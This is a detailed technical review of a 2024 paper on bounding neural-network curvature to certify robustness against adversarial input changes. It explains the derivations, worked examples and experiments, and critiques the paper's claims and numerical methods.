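# Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab)

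## Robustness certificates and the case for using curvature

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input below a stated size can alter a classifier's answer. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2024), Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab showed how to obtain such proofs from a limit on a network's curvature, which is how fast its slope changes. They also trained networks to have low curvature, which makes the proofs stronger.

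The paper addresses the problem that a network can recognise images well and still fail when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Anyone with access to the network can compute a small adjustment of the pixels that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the adjusted image an adversarial example. Such adjustments are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so good performance on ordinary noisy images is weak evidence of safety. Passing tests against known attacks is not much better evidence. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, recall that tailored attacks could break most of the defences proposed at one 2018 conference.

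A certificate covers every attack up to its stated size, including attacks not yet invented. But it guarantees only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate ensures that it stays wrong on nearby inputs. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified to at least a chosen distance. Entesari and colleagues cite safety-critical uses as motivation, but they write in their impact statement that they foresee no societal implications from this work alone.

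### Margins, slopes and curvature

For each input $x$, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class. The logit gap of a rival class is its score minus the correct one:

$$f_{iy}(x) = f_i(x) - f_y(x).$$

The classifier is right when this gap is negative for every rival. The size of the gap is the margin, the amount the rival must gain to tie. The question is how far the input must move before that happens.

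A norm measures how far a changed image is from the original. The $\ell_p$ norm raises the absolute change in each pixel to the power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 2$, this is ordinary Euclidean length. Entesari and colleagues use $p = 2$ in all their experiments, although their theory covers other values.

Computing the exact distance from an input to the nearest input classified differently is infeasible for most networks. Researchers instead compute a certified radius, a distance within which provably no change to the input can alter the predicted class. This radius may be much smaller than the true distance but never exceeds it.

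Certified radii rest on limits to how fast a function can change. Take tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, is steepest at zero and flattens towards both ends. Its slope at zero is 1, so its output never changes by more than its input does. That number is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. In general it is the smallest $L_f$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(z)\| \le L_f \, \|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x, z.$$

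For a differentiable function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the greatest length its gradient reaches anywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes this standard fact in its review.

A network has many inputs and several outputs, so its slope at a point is a whole matrix of first derivatives, the Jacobian $Df(x)$. For a single output, such as one logit gap, the Jacobian is the gradient. The curvature constant is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, the smallest $L_{Df}$ for which

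$$\|Df(x) - Df(z)\| \le L_{Df} \, \|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x, z.$$

Where second derivatives exist, the Lipschitz constant of the first derivative bounds their size. For tanh this constant is about 0.77, so changing the input by one unit changes the slope by at most 0.77.

Both constants describe the worst pair of points anywhere, which is more than a certificate for a single input needs. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored constant, which keeps one point fixed at the input of interest. For tanh at $x = 2$, where the curve is nearly flat, the anchored Lipschitz constant is below 0.582, compared with 1 for the whole curve.

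### From margin to certified radius

The Lipschitz certificate takes one line to derive. If the input moves by $\delta$, the logit gap can rise by at most the Lipschitz constant times the size of $\delta$:

$$f_{iy}(x+\delta) \le f_{iy}(x) + L_{f_{iy}} \|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays at or below zero as long as $\|\delta\|$ is no larger than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. The smallest such quotient over all rival classes is the certified radius:

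$$\min_{i \neq y} \frac{-f_{iy}(x)}{L_{f_{iy}}}.$$

Once the constant is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network. If we have only a constant $L$ for the whole vector of scores, the Euclidean version divides the margin by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ instead.

A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant is conservative. Suppose a toy classifier has one input number, two classes and the logit gap $\tanh(x)$, so that it is right for every negative $x$. At $x = -2$ the margin is 0.964. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is also 0.964, less than half the true distance of 2. The radius is this small because dividing by the Lipschitz constant amounts to assuming that the gap climbs at its maximum slope from the start, while the slope at $x = -2$ is only 0.071.

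If we know the slope at the input and have a curvature bound, which limits how fast the slope can change, we can assume less about the surrounding region. In the toy case, the slope starts at 0.071 and grows by at most 0.77 per unit of distance. After a distance $t$, the gap has therefore risen by at most $0.071t + 0.385t^2$, which stays below the margin until $t$ reaches 1.49. So 1.49 is also a certified radius, about 50% larger than the first. Anchored constants increase the radii to about 1.66 for the Lipschitz certificate and 1.83 for the curvature certificate.

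The curvature certificate is not always larger than the Lipschitz certificate. At $x = -0.2$, tanh is nearly at its steepest, so the curvature certificate cannot benefit from a small slope. The Lipschitz certificate there is 0.197 and the curvature certificate is 0.191, both with unanchored constants. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) say the gain from curvature occurs where the slope at the input is far below the Lipschitz constant and the curvature is moderate. Since both radii are valid, one can compute both and keep the larger.

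The literature names these certificates inconsistently. Entesari and colleagues name them by the highest derivative evaluated at the input, so the Lipschitz certificate, which evaluates none, is "zeroth-order", and the curvature certificate, which evaluates the gradient, is "first-order". Singla and Feizi call essentially the same use of curvature "second-order" because they count the derivative that they bound. The 2026 paper by Entesari and Fazlyab keeps the 2024 paper's convention, so its "second-order" bound uses the second derivatives at the input and a limit on how fast they change. The names "Lipschitz certificate" and "curvature certificate" avoid this ambiguity.

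### Which networks have a curvature constant

A network applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each unit's value between layers. The best known, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 despite the kink at zero, but its slope has no Lipschitz constant. Two points on either side of the kink, a distance $h$ apart, have slopes that differ by 1, so the ratio of slope change to distance is $1/h$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at such kinks. Unless the jumps in slope cancel, the network has no finite curvature constant, and the curvature certificate does not apply.

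Smooth activation functions avoid the problem. Singla and Feizi worked out the limits for tanh, sigmoid and softplus, and the limits for ELU and ReLU follow from their definitions.

| Activation | Steepest slope | Curvature constant |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.770 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| softplus | 1 | 0.25 |
| ELU (with α = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | none |

ELU equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $\alpha(e^z - 1)$ for negative $z$. Its second derivative does not exist at zero, so a method that relies on second derivatives fails there. Entesari and colleagues' definition compares Jacobians at two points instead, and they present ELU as a case it handles. This is true only for $\alpha = 1$, a condition they don't state. For any other $\alpha$, the slope jumps at zero from $\alpha$ to 1, so the definition fails for ELU as it does for ReLU.

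The method cannot certify an existing ReLU network, so one has to choose a smooth activation before training. It also cannot certify transformers, the architecture of language models, because their standard attention layers do not have even a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

### Two earlier uses of curvature

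Singla and Feizi were the first to prove bounds on the curvature of deep networks. They wrote the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of a single output as a sum with one term per hidden layer. They then bounded each term using the sizes of the weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. This gave a lower bound $m$ and an upper bound $M$ on the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure how sharply the function bends along its principal directions.

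Singla and Feizi still needed to turn these limits into a radius. Finding the nearest point where a rival class's logit equals the predicted class's is a non-convex minimisation problem, so a solver can stop at a point that isn't the nearest. They instead minimised half the squared distance plus a multiplier $\eta$ times the logit gap. For $\eta$ between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$, the limits on the Hessian make this sum convex, so a solver can find its true minimum. The largest minimum over that range of $\eta$ yields a certified radius. If the solver's final point lies on the decision boundary, the radius equals the true distance. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the two-, three- and four-layer networks they had trained with a curvature penalty met this condition for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of test images respectively.

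Singla and Feizi mainly compared their method with interval-bound training, which tracks the range of values that each unit can take and trains the network against the worst case. At a Euclidean distance of 1.58 on MNIST, they report certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for two, three and four layers, against 44.96%, 44.74% and 44.66% for the best interval-bound networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size is roughly equivalent to switching two or three pixels from black to white. Their networks also classified 95.6% to 98.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 88% to 90% for those interval-bound networks.

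The lead is large, but it shrinks with depth, from 25 percentage points to less than 9. Singla and Feizi expected their curvature bound to be loose for very deep networks, because it multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices. The lead also depends heavily on training. For a four-layer sigmoid network with ordinary training, the curvature method certified an average radius of 0.005, while CROWN, an existing method based on slopes, certified 0.195. After training with a mild curvature penalty, the curvature method certified 1.05 and CROWN 0.41. Another weakness is that, by default, Singla and Feizi computed the radius against the runner-up class only. A class with a lower score can overtake the predicted class at a smaller perturbation if its logit gap rises more steeply, so a full certificate has to check every rival.

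Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came to curvature with a different purpose. They wanted networks no more nonlinear than the task requires, with gradients stable enough to help explain a network's decisions and with better resistance to attack. Multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten without making it any less linear, so they divided the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient and called the result normalized curvature, $\mathcal{C}_f$. For a network composed of layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$ they derived

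$$\mathcal{C}_f(x) \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} n_i \, \mathcal{C}_{f_i}(x) \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \|\nabla f_j(x)\|.$$

Each layer contributes its own curvature, amplified by the slopes of all the layers before it. (The printed theorem takes the product up to layer $i$, but the proof in the appendix supports the version here, which stops one layer earlier.) The factor $n_i$ is the number of units in the layer. Srinivas and colleagues regard it as inconsequential because they wanted only to reduce curvature and did not need its actual value. A certificate depends on that value, and the factor would make the term for a layer of 1,024 units 1,024 times larger.

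In training they penalised a simpler quantity, built from the sharpness of each activation function and the scale of each normalization layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the average normalized curvature of a standard 18-layer network from 271 to 70, with accuracy almost unchanged at 77%. Accuracy under adversarial changes of Euclidean size 0.1 rose only from 37.6% to 39.7%. A penalty on the gradient alone raised it to 61.1%, and the two penalties together raised it to 63.4%. These results are for one kind of attack, and there is no proof that a stronger one would fail.

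The width factor arises because the second derivatives of a layer with many outputs form a three-way array, and Srinivas and colleagues bounded its norm by flattening it into a matrix. Entesari and colleagues avoid the array by bounding the change in the Jacobian directly, layer by layer. This removes the explicit width factor and covers networks with several outputs at once.

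## Bounding curvature layer by layer

A network is a chain of functions in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of two composed functions, then apply that bound once per layer.

### Joining two functions

Let $h(x) = f(g(x))$, where $g$ acts first. The chain rule gives the Jacobian of $h$ as a product:

$$Dh(x) = Df(g(x))\,Dg(x).$$

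Between two points $x$ and $z$, both factors change at once. Adding and subtracting the mixed term $Df(g(x))\,Dg(z)$ separates the two changes:

$$Dh(x) - Dh(z) = Df(g(x))\,[Dg(x) - Dg(z)] + [Df(g(x)) - Df(g(z))]\,Dg(z).$$

The first bracket is at most $L_{Dg}\|x-z\|$ in size, and the factor in front of it is at most $L_f$. For the second bracket, note that $g(x)$ and $g(z)$ are at most $L_g\|x-z\|$ apart. The bracket is therefore at most $L_{Df}L_g\|x-z\|$, and $Dg(z)$ contributes another factor of $L_g$. In the Euclidean norm, this gives Theorem 3.1 of the paper:

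$$L_{Dh} \le L_f\,L_{Dg} + L_{Df}\,L_g^2.$$

The first term is the inner function's curvature times the outer function's steepness. The second is the outer function's curvature times the square of the inner function's steepness. The steepness is squared because a steeper inner function moves the outer function's input further, which changes the outer slope more, and that change is then multiplied by the inner slope.

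For example, the curvature constant of tanh is $4/(3\sqrt3)$, or about 0.770, and the theorem can be used to bound the curvature of $\tanh(\tanh(2x))$. Doubling the input doubles the slope and quadruples the curvature, so the inner function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 3.08. The theorem gives $1 \times 3.08 + 0.770 \times 2^2 = 6.16$, but the second derivative never exceeds about 4.15. The bound is nearly 50% too high because it combines maxima that occur at different inputs. It uses an outer slope of 1 and an inner slope of 2, but the outer slope is 0.73 where the inner function bends most, and the inner slope is 1.13 where the outer function bends most.

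### From two functions to a network

Number the layers from 0. Let $\ell_k$ and $c_k$ be the Lipschitz and curvature constants of layer $k$ alone, and let $L_k$ and $C_k$ be bounds on the same constants for the first $k$ layers together. Treating layer $k$ as the outer function and everything before it as the inner one turns the theorem into a recursion (Corollary 3.4):

$$C_{k+1} = c_k L_k^2 + \ell_k C_k, \qquad C_0 = 0,\; L_0 = 1.$$

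Algorithm 1 of the paper runs through the layers in order. At each layer it does the following:

1. Bound $\ell_k$ and $c_k$ from the layer's weights.
2. Compute $C_{k+1}$ from the recursion.
3. Compute $L_{k+1}$, ready for the next layer.

After the last layer, $C$ bounds the curvature of the whole network at every input. The calculation uses only the weights and the activation function, so it needs no data. Most of the work is computing matrix norms. The calculation also applies directly to convolutional layers, while Singla and Feizi's method required first writing each convolution as a huge ordinary matrix.

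How fast the bound grows with depth depends largely on how steep the layers are. Suppose every layer has a curvature constant of 1. If every layer also has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and we obtain $L_k$ by multiplying these constants, the bound is 1, 6, 28 and 120 after one, two, three and four layers, and 2,016 after six. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead, the bound equals the number of layers.

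Entesari and colleagues claim too much when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first method to give provable second-derivative bounds for general sequential networks. A 2022 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues already bounds the normalized curvature of a composition of layers, and one form of it holds for all inputs at once. Multiplying that bound by a Lipschitz constant of the network gives a bound on the Hessian itself. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge a similar recursive bound by Singla and Feizi and a similar formula, in a different matrix norm, by Dombrowski and colleagues. Entesari and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for its low-curvature architecture but do not discuss its theorem. Their actual advances are narrower, such as removing the width factor from the 2022 bound.

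### Better Lipschitz constants

The recursion squares $L_k$, so overestimating the Lipschitz constant loosens the curvature bound considerably. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but crude, since it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

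Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, introduced a better method called LipLT. It relies on the fact that common activation functions never decrease. The slope of tanh, for instance, lies between 0 and 1. We can therefore write $\tanh(z) = z/2 + \psi(z)$, where the slope of the remainder $\psi$ lies between −½ and ½. The linear parts of successive layers then combine into a single matrix, whose norm may be much smaller than the product of the separate norms. For a network $W_2\tanh(W_1x)$ with one hidden layer, this gives

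$$L \le \tfrac12\|W_2W_1\| + \tfrac12\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

Suppose $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate, $W_2$ doubles the second, and each leaves the other coordinate unchanged. The product of their norms is 4, but $W_2W_1$ doubles each coordinate once, so its norm is 2. LipLT gives a bound of 3, while the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

For deeper networks, LipLT uses its own recursion, which adds up the contributions of the remainders from all layers. The number of matrix norms it needs grows with the square of the depth, but Fazlyab and colleagues compute many of them in parallel on a graphics processor, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. They prove that the resulting bound is never worse than the plain product. On an MNIST network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, LipLT reduced the average Lipschitz bound for the difference between two logits from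 266 to 64. They trained that network with LipLT in the loss function, so the gain on other networks may differ.

LipSDP, an earlier method from Fazlyab's group, can give more accurate estimates by solving a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices), but this takes too much computation for large networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2026) breaks such a program into smaller parts and uses information about the input region to tighten the estimate. Since the curvature recursion works with any valid Lipschitz bound, better estimators could replace LipLT, although a Lipschitz bound that holds only in one region would give a curvature bound that is also limited to that region.

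LipLT improves $L_k$, which covers the layers before layer $k$, but the recursion still multiplies $C_k$ by the Lipschitz constant of each later layer in turn. The same add-and-subtract argument would allow a single LipLT bound for all the later layers together, though Algorithm 1 does not use one.

### The curvature of a single layer

The paper considers layers of the form

$$h(x) = Hx + G\,\Phi(Wx),$$

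where $\Phi$ applies the activation function $\phi$ to each unit. With $H = 0$ and $G$ the identity matrix, this is a plain layer. A nonzero $H$ allows for a residual layer, in which part of the input bypasses the activation. The Jacobian is

$$Dh(x) = H + G\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(Wx))\,W,$$

and only the diagonal matrix in the middle depends on $x$. If the input moves by a distance $d$, the value entering unit $i$ moves by at most $d$ times the length of $w_i$, the $i$-th row of $W$. Its slope then changes by at most $L_{\phi'}\|w_i\|d$, where $L_{\phi'}$ is the curvature constant of the activation. Taking the worst unit gives Proposition 3.5:

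$$c \le L_{\phi'}\,\|G\|\,\|W\|\,\max_i\|w_i\|.$$

This charges every unit for the longest row. For plain layers, Theorem 3.9 improves on it by charging each unit for its own row:

$$c \le L_{\phi'}\,\|TW\|, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\|w_1\|, \|w_2\|, \dots).$$

For a layer with weight rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the norm of $W$ is $\sqrt5$ and the longest row has length 2, so Proposition 3.5 multiplies the activation's constant by their product, 4.47. The rows of $TW$ are $(4,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which reduces the factor to $\sqrt{17}$, or 4.12. With tanh, the two bounds are 3.44 and 3.17, and the layer's true curvature constant is about 3.13.

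Theorem 3.9 relies on writing the entries of the Jacobian as one long vector, which is the output of an ordinary layer with activation function $\phi'$. Any method for bounding a Lipschitz constant then applies to this layer, and the theorem uses an explicit solution of the LipSDP conditions. The resulting bound also holds for the Jacobian matrix because the Euclidean length of the vector is at least the matrix norm.

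Theorem 3.8 uses the same idea for layers with a general $G$. It replaces $\|G\|\max_i\|w_i\|$ with the norm of a matrix $A$ whose entries are products of entries of $G$ and $W$. The resulting bound is never worse than the one in Proposition 3.5, and for plain layers the two are equal. It takes more computation because $A$ has a row for every pair of an input and an output, which is more than a million rows for a layer with 1,024 of each.

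The formulas above are for the Euclidean norm. The paper also states versions for other norms, but these need a correction before its certificates can use them. The error appears for a single unit $\phi(x_1+x_2)$ when the change to the input is measured by the largest change in either coordinate. The certificate then requires a bound on the sum of the absolute changes in the two gradient entries. If both coordinates move by a small amount $t$, the value entering the unit moves by $2t$, and each gradient entry can change by almost $2L_{\phi'}t$. The correct constant is therefore $4L_{\phi'}$, but Proposition 3.5 in its general form gives $2L_{\phi'}$ because the paper measures the Jacobian, which is a row here, in a norm suited to a column. Its proofs also allow a different choice of norm that gives the correct constant. The experiments are unaffected because they all use the Euclidean norm.

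### Anchoring the bound at an input

Anchored constants, which keep one of the two compared points fixed at the input $x$, can tighten the layer-by-layer bound too. Entesari and colleagues define the anchored Lipschitz constant as

$$L_f(x) = \sup_{z \ne x} \frac{\|f(x)-f(z)\|}{\|x-z\|},$$

and the anchored curvature constant $L_{Df}(x)$ in the same way, with the Jacobian in place of $f$. The other point $z$ still ranges over all inputs, so an anchored constant holds at any distance from $x$. The largest anchored constant over all $x$ is the ordinary one.

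Theorem 3.2 adapts the rule for two functions:

$$L_{Dh}(x) \le L_f\,L_{Dg}(x) + \|Dg(x)\|\,L_{Df}(g(x))\,L_g(x).$$

The first term keeps the ordinary constant $L_f$ because its outer Jacobian is evaluated at the moving point. In the second term, the slope of $g$ at $x$ replaces one of the two factors of $L_g$, and an anchored constant replaces the other. The resulting bound can be much tighter than the global one. For $\tanh(\tanh(2x))$ at $x = 1$, where the curve is nearly flat, the anchored bound is 2.11, compared with a true anchored value of about 2.00 and a global bound of 6.16. At $x = 0$, where the function is steepest, the anchored bound is 4.66.

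The theorem requires anchored constants for the activation function. For tanh, the worst second point is where a line through the anchor point is tangent to the curve. Finding it requires a numerical search, so Entesari and colleagues solve the problem once for a grid of points, then look up the values. An input that falls between grid points can have a larger constant than its nearest neighbour on the grid. The lookup must therefore round the constant up to preserve the proof, and they do not say whether theirs does.

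Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab compared anchored and ordinary bounds on fully connected MNIST networks with three to six layers, averaging the anchored values over the test images. Anchoring lowered both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds. They published the results only as plots, with axes running from about 8 to 13 for the Lipschitz bounds and from about 300 to 1,000 for the curvature bounds. The average reduction in curvature is therefore at most roughly threefold.

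Curvature bounds of this size are too large to be very useful. Even if the gradient at the input is zero, the curvature certificate improves on the Lipschitz certificate only when the Lipschitz certificate is below $2L/C$, where $L$ and $C$ are the Lipschitz and curvature bounds. For values within the plotted ranges, that threshold is at most about 0.09. This is a small distance for MNIST, where Singla and Feizi certified images at 1.58.

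### How loose the bound is

A second MNIST experiment compared the new bound with Singla and Feizi's. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network with a curvature penalty and bounded its curvature by both methods. They then used Singla and Feizi's optimisation procedure to turn both bounds into certified radii, so any difference in the radii came from the bounds. The new bound gave larger radii, but the experiment used only one network, and the paper plots the results without giving averages. The penalty was probably the new bound itself, as in the paper's other experiments. If so, the training favoured the new method. There is also no proof that the new bound is always smaller.

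The new bound improves on an older one but may still be far above the true curvature. The paper does not compare the bound with the actual curvature of its networks, and it leaves tighter bounds for deeper networks to future work. The overestimate may grow with depth, as it does in the toy example. Adding a third tanh to $\tanh(\tanh(2x))$ raises the bound from 6.16 to 9.24, while the true maximum rises only from about 4.15 to 5.00. The overestimate grows from 49% to 85%, even though the added layer has a Lipschitz constant of only 1.

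Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured far more slack in a different architecture. He used the same two-term chain rule to bound the curvature of a transformer's normalization step followed by a small feedforward network. On five small trained transformers, the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature he found by sampling. His bound for the normalization step alone was only 13 to 16 times too large, and he attributes most of the slack to the composition. Sampling can miss the worst point, so the true overestimate may be smaller. His feedforward network also multiplies two signals together, unlike the layers in the 2024 paper, so the figures cannot be applied to image classifiers. They do show how loose a bound built from products of norms can become after very few steps.

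### Whether the computed number is a true bound

The theorems require exact matrix norms or upper bounds on them. In practice, Entesari and colleagues estimate the norm of a matrix $W$ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W$ and its transpose and rescales it to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the length of $Wv$ estimates the norm. Since $W$ can't stretch a unit vector by more than its norm, the estimate approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, which can make a certificate invalid.

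"Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks" assumes one power iteration per norm in its running-time analysis, citing earlier work as justification. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, one iteration from an evenly split starting vector gives a norm of 1.96 instead of 2. A 2% error is harmless in a training penalty, but the recursion multiplies such errors. With plain products in a six-layer network, the last layer's contribution contains eleven estimated norms. If each is 2% too low, the contribution is about 20% too low.

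The paper does not report how many iterations produced the final certificates, so they are proofs only if the norms had converged or the calculation included a safety margin. The bound is probably loose enough to absorb a small error, but this is not guaranteed. The problem is easy to fix after training. For fully connected layers, one can compute the norm to high precision with a singular value decomposition and round up. Another option is to take the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of $(W^\top W)^m$ and then its $2m$-th root. The result is never below the true norm and approaches it as $m$ grows.

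## What the bound proves about an input

The curvature calculation for the toy classifier $\tanh(x)$ extends to networks with many inputs, and Entesari and colleagues use it to derive a formula for the certified radius. For some inputs, they can also prove that a change of a certain size alters the predicted class.

### The certified radius

Let $m$ be the margin at the input $x$, $g$ the length of the gradient of a rival's logit gap there, and $C$ the gap's curvature constant, either global or anchored at $x$. Suppose the input moves in a straight line to $x+\delta$. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient has changed by at most $Ct\|\delta\|$. Over the whole line, this change can add at most $\int_0^1 Ct\|\delta\|^2\,dt = \tfrac{C}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ to the gap, so

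$$f_{iy}(x+\delta) \le f_{iy}(x) + \nabla f_{iy}(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac{C}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

The worst direction is along the gradient, because it maximises the middle term and the last term depends only on distance. A move of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction raises the bound to $-m + g\varepsilon + \tfrac{C}{2}\varepsilon^2$. The curvature certificate is the distance at which this expression reaches zero (Proposition 2.1):

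$$\varepsilon_1 = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Cm}}{C}.$$

As with the Lipschitz certificate, the smallest value over all rivals counts.

Suppose the margin is 2, the Lipschitz constant 4, the gradient norm 1 and the curvature constant 2. The Lipschitz certificate is $2/4 = 0.5$. The curvature certificate is $(-1+\sqrt{9})/2 = 1.0$, twice as large.

Proposition 2.2 gives the amount of curvature at which this advantage disappears. The curvature certificate is at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate $\varepsilon_0$ if, for every rival,

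$$C \le \frac{2(m - g\varepsilon_0)}{\varepsilon_0^2}.$$

In the example, the limit is $2(2-0.5)/0.25 = 12$. At a curvature of 12, both radii are 0.5. At 24, the curvature certificate's radius falls to 0.37.

Combining the two bounds can sometimes certify a larger radius than either does alone. At a distance $t$ from the input, the slope can exceed neither the ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ nor $g + Ct$. With a curvature of 12, the second limit reaches the Lipschitz constant of 4 at a distance of 0.25, and beyond that the Lipschitz constant is the smaller limit. Adding up the rise permitted by the smaller limit at each distance gives a certified radius of 0.59, compared with 0.5 from either certificate alone. Entesari and colleagues do not combine the limits in this way.

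Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab found that the curvature certificate was larger for every test image on a six-layer fully connected network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But they had trained that network with a penalty on the curvature bound, which biases the comparison towards the curvature certificate.

Given the same curvature bound and an exact solver, Singla and Feizi's numerical procedure always yields a radius at least as large as the formula in Proposition 2.1, because it evaluates the network at points away from the input, while the formula relies on the quadratic bound there. The formula takes less computation, since it needs only the scores and one gradient per rival class once the curvature constants are known.

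### Proving that an attack exists

The curvature constant also limits how far the gap can fall short of a straight-line prediction. If the input moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, the gap rises by at least $g\varepsilon - \tfrac{C}{2}\varepsilon^2$. This guaranteed rise is largest at $\varepsilon = g/C$, where it equals $g^2/(2C)$. If that is at least the margin, the rival must catch up no later than

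$$\bar\varepsilon_1 = \frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2Cm}}{C}.$$

This distance is the attack certificate (Proposition 2.4). It exists only if some rival satisfies $g^2 \ge 2Cm$, and if the two sides are equal, it guarantees only a tie. One rival that meets this condition is enough, whereas a certified radius has to hold against every rival.

Proposition 2.3 states that the largest distance at which the prediction is safe equals the smallest distance at which it can change, so the true distance to the nearest class change lies between the certified radius and the attack certificate. With a gradient norm of 3 and the other values unchanged, the curvature certificate is 0.56 and the attack certificate is 1.0. A linear approximation gives a tie at $m/g = 0.67$. This estimate always lies between the two certificates, and both approach it as the curvature falls to zero. With the original gradient norm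 of 1, no attack certificate exists, because $g^2 = 1$ is less than $2Cm = 8$.

Entesari and colleagues tested a six-layer fully connected network that classified 56.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, its certified accuracy was 47.16%. They obtained attack certificates for 808 images, 645 of them within that radius. No method can certify those 645 images at 36/255, so the network's robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack within the radius, is at most 49.74%.

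In the same experiment, projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary attack that takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer, gives a tighter cap than the attack certificates. It left 48.46% of the images correctly classified. Of the 903 correctly classified but uncertified images, PGD caused the network to misclassify 773, leaving 130 undecided. The attack certificates settle only 645 of the 903, leaving 258 undecided.

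An attack certificate saves the work of running the attack, but that work is small. The certificate specifies the successful change, a single step along a known gradient, so one can take that step and run the network once to see whether the class changes, without any curvature bound. The proof also places no limits on pixel values, so the altered input may not be a valid image.

Attack certificates were rarer on a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its output never changes by more than its input does. Entesari and colleagues obtained them for about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, or 3%, all at distances below 0.07. The low number is unsurprising because the gradient of a logit gap in such a network has length at most $\sqrt2$. The existence condition therefore requires a margin no larger than $1/C$, which limits certificates to inputs that are close to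 a tie.

### Bounding outputs over a region

Reachability analysis bounds all the outputs a network can produce over a region of inputs, rather than one logit gap around one input. For a network that steers a drone, the region might contain every position and velocity the drone could have now, and the aim would be to prove that the drone cannot hit an obstacle in the next second.

The exact set of outputs is usually too hard to compute, so researchers enclose it in a polyhedron by bounding how far the outputs can extend in several chosen directions. If the polyhedron avoids the obstacle, the controller is safe over that step, but an overlap is inconclusive because it may contain no reachable point.

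Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, applied the quadratic bound to this problem with constants that hold only inside the region. They first bound the values that can enter each unit. If the value entering a tanh unit stays between 2 and 3, for instance, its slope is at most 0.071 and its second derivative at most 0.14 in size, compared with 1 and 0.77 over the whole curve. They then bound the Hessian of a single output $J$ by

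$$\|\nabla^2 J(x)\| \le \sum_{l} \left\|\frac{\partial z^{(l)}}{\partial x}\right\|^2 \max_j \, h^{(l)}_j \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial a^{(l)}_j}\right|,$$

where $z^{(l)}$ and $a^{(l)}$ are the values entering and leaving the units of hidden layer $l$, and $h^{(l)}_j$ is the local limit on a unit's second derivative. Each layer's term combines the squared steepness of the network before it, the curvature of its activation and the steepness of the network after it. The layer-by-layer recursion of the 2024 ICML paper has the same structure when written out in full, but it uses global constants.

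The steepness terms come from a local version of LipLT. The original method splits off a linear part whose slope is the midpoint of the activation's slope range. When units have different ranges, this can give a looser bound than multiplying the layers' norms. In a small example from Sharifi and Fazlyab, the midpoint gives a Lipschitz bound of 6.56 and the product gives 6.22. They instead split off half of each unit's maximum slope, which gives 6.09 in the example and is provably never looser than the product.

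Even local bounds are loose for large regions, so Sharifi and Fazlyab use branch and bound. The algorithm halves the region with the highest upper bound, bounds the output on each half and repeats until the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Curvature is most useful late in this process, because halving a region's width halves the Lipschitz allowance but reduces the quadratic term to a quarter.

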